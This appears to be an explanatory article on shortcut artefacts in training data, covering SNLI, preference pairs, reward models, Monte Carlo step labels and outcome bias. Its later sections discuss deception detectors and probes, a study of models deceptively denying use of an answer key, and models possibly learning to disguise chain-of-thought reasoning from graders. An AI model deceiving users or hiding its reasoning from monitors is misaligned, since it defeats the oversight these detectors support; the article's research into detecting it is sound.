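SNLI is still in use, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that words such as "not" and "nobody" remain among the strongest clues to contradiction. Its training method gives less weight to examples with obvious clues, and removing that mechanism lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. It is hard to tell from this small difference whether the method works, because the test set contains the same artefacts and models can score well by using them.

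### Preference labels that follow the generating model

Preference data has a similar structure. Each example contains a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂. A reward model *r* usually learns from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training raises this probability for the chosen answers. It therefore favours every feature that is more common among them, whatever the reason. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs to train a language model without a separate reward model.

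A recent shortcut makes the labelling process unusually easy to see. Developers have a larger and a smaller model answer each prompt, and always treat the larger model's answer as the chosen one. Nobody compares the answers, so the label is simply the identity of the model that wrote them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single feature of style then reveals. If the larger model uses the feature in a share *p*₁ of its answers and the smaller in a share *p*₂, the best guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

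½ + ½ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|.

Suppose every preference pair labels a larger model's answer as chosen and a smaller model's answer as rejected. If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller in 30%, a reward model can identify the chosen answer 75% of the time from bold text alone, guessing when both answers or neither use it. Adding more pairs made this way doesn't help, because bold text remains more common in the chosen answers.

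An average over the whole dataset can hide the clue. Suppose the larger model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, each model uses headings in half of its answers, so the formula gives 50%. Within each subject it gives 80%, and a model trained on these answers can easily tell maths from code. Checks for such clues therefore have to cover each type of prompt separately.

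Curci and colleagues measured the length of the answers in several datasets built from the same prompts:

| Source of the chosen and rejected answers | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a language model | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |

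For the OLMo 2 pair, length is almost useless for telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but formatting is useful. On school maths problems, a classifier that saw only formatting features, such as bold text and hash marks, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.83. For another pair, the AUROC was 1.00.

Training on single-pair data brought little benefit. One small model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when trained on the original dataset, but lost an average of 0.1 points when trained on the single-pair versions. During training, models learned to prefer the chosen answers much more reliably on single-pair data, as would be expected if they were learning style.

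In the original dataset, a judge also compared the answers, whereas the size rule labels the larger model's answer as better even when it is wrong. To reduce this confound, the team drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark results, still without a judge. Three of the four models they trained improved more than with single pairs. All the gains were still well below those from the judged data, so variety among the generating models seems to explain only part of the difference. The team did not edit the style features directly, which would be a cleaner test.

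### Artefact or real preference

When people choose between answers, a feature that predicts their choice may also be one they want. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a case where this is implausible. In RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the chosen maths answers put the result in a box with the command `\boxed{}`, while the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". A reward model can pass the test by recognising the box, even though this difference has nothing to do with the mathematics.

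Human preferences about descriptions of emotion are harder to interpret. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, examined a benchmark in which a judge receives a video and two descriptions of the emotions in it, and must predict which description a rater preferred. Seven systems wrote the descriptions. The scores are weighted F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, and guessing gives about 50:

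| What the judge uses | All 1,625 pairs | The 552 pairs in which the usual winner lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only length and which system wrote each description | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| The text of both descriptions | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| The text, 12 video frames and the sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |

The first judge had no access to the text of the descriptions, yet it did about as well as two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. Those models weren't given the systems' names but could infer them, since a simple classifier identified which system wrote a description from its wording 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%.

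A system that wins 79% of the time may describe emotions better, in which case its name is valid evidence of quality. But nobody can tell from the name whether a particular description fits a particular video. The scores in the last column are low partly because of how the researchers chose those pairs. They include every pair in which the rater mistakenly preferred the weaker system, and each pair had only one rater. Access to the video barely improved the score, which is a more damaging result than the low scores.

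When *Style over Substance* trained a judge to ignore length and the systems' win rates, the judge's score fell to 50.5. This could mean the labels contained little besides these two signals, but the paper notes that the method may also remove real quality that correlates with style.

Comparing answers from the same model avoids part of this problem. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) related people's ratings to features of the answers while holding constant the prompt, the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more. Because the model was held constant, length can't be a proxy for the identity of a better model. Raters apparently like longer answers, or like what the extra words contain, so a reward model that favours length partly matches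 their taste.

Raters' preferences may still be the wrong target. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer, but that preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for safety. A reward model could predict these preferences perfectly and still steer a medical assistant badly, just as a hospital can go wrong by predicting patients' costs instead of their needs.

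Some preference datasets have no obvious clue to which answer was chosen. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined one in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and neither length nor similarity to the prompt separated the two groups.

Editing the answers is a more direct way to test what a judge rewards. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model make an answer vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to be more precise at roughly the same length. If a reward model prefers the vague version, length can't be the reason. Asking people to compare the same two versions would show whether they share the preference.

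Developers can then correct for a clue during training. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) does this for several features, including length, vocabulary variety and flattery (rated from 0 to 10 by a language model). Correcting for flattery is easy to justify. When correcting for length, the developer has to decide how much of the raters' preference to respect, and can't determine that from the preference data.

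### Scoring an answer without its question

Hiding the question from a reward model is the counterpart of hiding the premise in natural language inference. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried this with reward models for mathematics. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose the one it scored highest. These are the averages over four benchmarks for a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters:

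| Solutions to choose from | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 66.2% | 66.0% |
| 16 | 66.5% | 66.1% |

The language model alone scored 64.4%, so with 16 solutions, the reward model kept 1.7 of its 2.1 points of improvement without being given the problem.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume. That reading is reasonable, but their result is weaker evidence of an artefact than the SNLI result. An SNLI hypothesis alone contains no legitimate information about whether it follows from an unseen caption, whereas a worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, and a teacher could find an arithmetic slip in it without the question. The reward model's scores also depended on the question when it was included. Changing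 the numbers in the question altered the scores more than removing the question did.

A stronger test makes the right choice depend on the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four answers in different styles and pairs each with a prompt written to suit it. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, casual one suits a workshop for teenagers. If the test compares each prompt's intended answer with the other three, a reward model that ignores the prompt gets exactly 6 of the 12 comparisons right, because it ranks the four answers the same way every time. The study lists results for four reward models on this test. The best averaged 70%, so it used the prompt but often failed to follow it.

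In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) propose scoring each answer under its own prompt, paraphrases of that prompt, a generic instruction and wrong prompts. This distinguishes a model whose scores depend on the right question from one whose scores only vary with wording.

Their other experiments show that a score's dependence on the prompt can be useful. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing in training. Even so, when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score and used the adjusted scores to select the best 30% of answers from many prompts, the selected answers were worse for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts in that dataset had better answers than others, and the averages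 reflected this.

### Step labels derived from the final answer

In mathematics, a reward model can score each step of a solution. Human labels for steps are expensive, so developers often estimate them by *Monte Carlo* sampling:

1. A language model writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. For each step, a language model continues from that point several times, for example eight.
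3. The program compares each continuation's final answer with the known one.
4. The step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Alternatively, its label is the share that do.

These labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from a given point, which differs from whether the step is valid. If each continuation succeeds with probability *v*, the chance that the step counts as correct is

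1 − (1 − *v*)⁸.

Suppose a step contains a mistake, but 10% of continuations repair it. The step then has a 57% chance of being counted as correct. On a very hard problem, a valid step might lead to the right answer only 5% of the time, so it has a 66% chance of being counted as wrong.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models trained on step labels from different sources. They used two tests. In best-of-8, the reward model chooses among eight solutions, and only the final answer counts. In ProcessBench, it must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score there combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on sound ones:

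| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, public dataset | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling, the team's own dataset | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests nearly reverse the order. Human labels were best for finding mistakes, with the least data, but third for choosing right answers. The second and third rows make the fairest comparison, because they use the same solutions. (Taking the most common answer among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, better than any of these reward models.)

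The errors on competition problems fit the explanation that valid steps look wrong when continuations fail. On one set of these problems, the reward model trained on the team's sampled labels accepted only 41% of the sound solutions, while the one trained on human labels accepted 87%. The model trained on the public dataset erred in the other direction, accepting 94% of the sound solutions but finding only 7% of the mistakes.

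Zhang and colleagues then looked at solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A model trained on the public sampled labels found the mistake in 3.8% of these cases, averaged over four sets of problems, while the same base model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. A model that judges steps should be most useful on these solutions, because checking the final answer can't reveal the mistake.

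Researchers have described a drift in step reward models from judging the process towards judging the outcome. In four publicly available models, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions. This pattern alone doesn't prove the drift, since the last step can be the first wrong one, but step reward models' failure to notice mistakes behind right answers makes the drift a more convincing explanation. Evaluation can add to the drift, because developers who choose between reward models by their best-of-8 scores will tend to keep those that judge final answers well, and these scores don't show whether the models have become worse at judging the steps.

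To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the sampled labels and a language model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The sampled labels would be right for a program that searches for a solution. It has to choose which unfinished attempt to continue, so it should predict the chance of success from each one. The mistake is using that prediction to judge the step itself.

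### Detectors that read the instruction

Training a deception detector requires examples of deception, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct a language model to deceive. Suppose a developer collects 500 lies by telling a model to deceive the user, and 500 honest replies by telling it to be truthful. A detector that reads the whole transcript, including the instructions, can separate the two sets perfectly by looking for the word "deceive". If it learns only this, it will miss lies that a model tells without such an instruction.

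Showing the detector only the reply removes this clue from the text it receives. This doesn't work for a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, because those numbers depend on everything earlier in the conversation and can reflect the instruction even at the last word of the reply. The developer would have to delete the instruction from the model's own input and run the reply through the model again. The developer can also test the detector on truthful replies from models that were instructed to deceive and on lies that nobody requested. A detector that had learned to recognize the instruction would flag the truthful replies and miss the unrequested lies.

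*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a related case, in which text in the context can help a probe detect deception. A language model answers a multiple-choice question with an answer key in view and is then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. The probe has to distinguish honest replies to this follow-up from deceptive ones. By default, the software removes the model's reasoning about the first question before the follow-up. Keeping that reasoning raised the AUROC of all four probes on every model compared, though two of the probes barely improved on Kimi K3.

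The kept reasoning mentioned the answer key in 98% to 100% of the deceptive cases but only 60% to 74% of the honest ones. The formula used for style features in preference data also gives the AUROC of a yes-or-no clue, so a rule that looked only for a mention of the key would score between 0.62 and 0.70. According to the study, part of the probes' gain may come from detecting the hint in the text.

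Part of the gain may also be legitimate. If a model writes "I would have chosen B, but the key says C", that is real evidence about whether its later denial is true. A detector may use that evidence if the reasoning will be available in real use, but not if the aim is to catch deception that a model never puts into words. Hiding only the mentions of the key would show how much of the gain came from them and how much came from the rest of the reasoning.

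Without the reasoning, the probes had plenty of room for improvement. At their own thresholds, two of the four flagged at most 42% of the lies on any model. The other two wrongly flagged 20% to 97% of honest replies from Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano.

An easy way to check examples for revealing wording is to have another language model read them. In the baseline from *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), a language model sees one reply and two possible sets of instructions, and picks the set that produced the reply. It answers twice, with the options in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the first. A high score means that a detector could succeed by noticing overt wording. A low score is only mildly reassuring because, according to the study's title, other methods find differences that this kind of check misses.

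A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, helps a detector only as long as training doesn't teach the model to disguise that reasoning. OpenAI normally withholds the chain of thought from the automated graders that set rewards during reinforcement learning, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that some graders received it by accident during the training of recent models.

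### When hindsight belongs in the label

An outcome may inform the label as long as it never reaches the input. What the outcome can legitimately show about the case depends on what the label is supposed to measure.

Some outcomes reveal a fact that already existed. If a test fails, the mistake was in the code when the programmer submitted it. Other outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an AI agent deleting old files loses someone's data in 1% of cases if it checks for a backup first, and in 10% if it doesn't. Labels based on the result would mark 99% of the careful deletions and 90% of the careless ones as good.

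These labels are a noisy but fair measure of risk, and a reward model with enough examples can learn from them that careless deletion fails ten times as often as careful deletion. But for nine in ten careless deletions, they are wrong about whether the agent behaved responsibly. If a grader checked whether the agent had looked for a backup, the model could learn the same thing from far fewer examples.

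*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the task is to judge the decision itself. A grader who knows that a deletion lost data may call it careless even if it was done carefully. The label then mixes the quality of the decision with luck, and nobody can tell afterwards how much each contributed. The step reward models of Zhang and colleagues show how a model can similarly learn to tolerate bad steps when the result is good, but their labels came from outcomes by design. The experiments don't measure how much knowing the outcome sways a person or a language model asked to grade the steps.

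Hiding the outcome also has a drawback. *CUARewardBench* (2025) tests models that judge computer-using agents. One of its prompts gives the judge only the steps up to the one under review, and the paper notes that such a judge can't see how an action affects the rest of the task. For example, a click that looks sensible may lead to a dead end. The paper describes this prompt's criteria as more relaxed than those of a prompt that shows more steps, but the prompts also differ in wording, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight.

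An experiment could isolate the effect of a stated outcome on ratings by showing three groups of graders the same steps with no outcome, the true outcome, or a false outcome. If the ratings of the last two groups differ, the stated outcome has affected them. If the group shown the true outcome also finds more mistakes that independent experts confirm, knowing the outcome has helped graders find real mistakes too. In everyday labelling, graders could rate each decision before they learn the outcome, and then change a rating only by pointing to something in the record that the decision-maker could have seen at the time.
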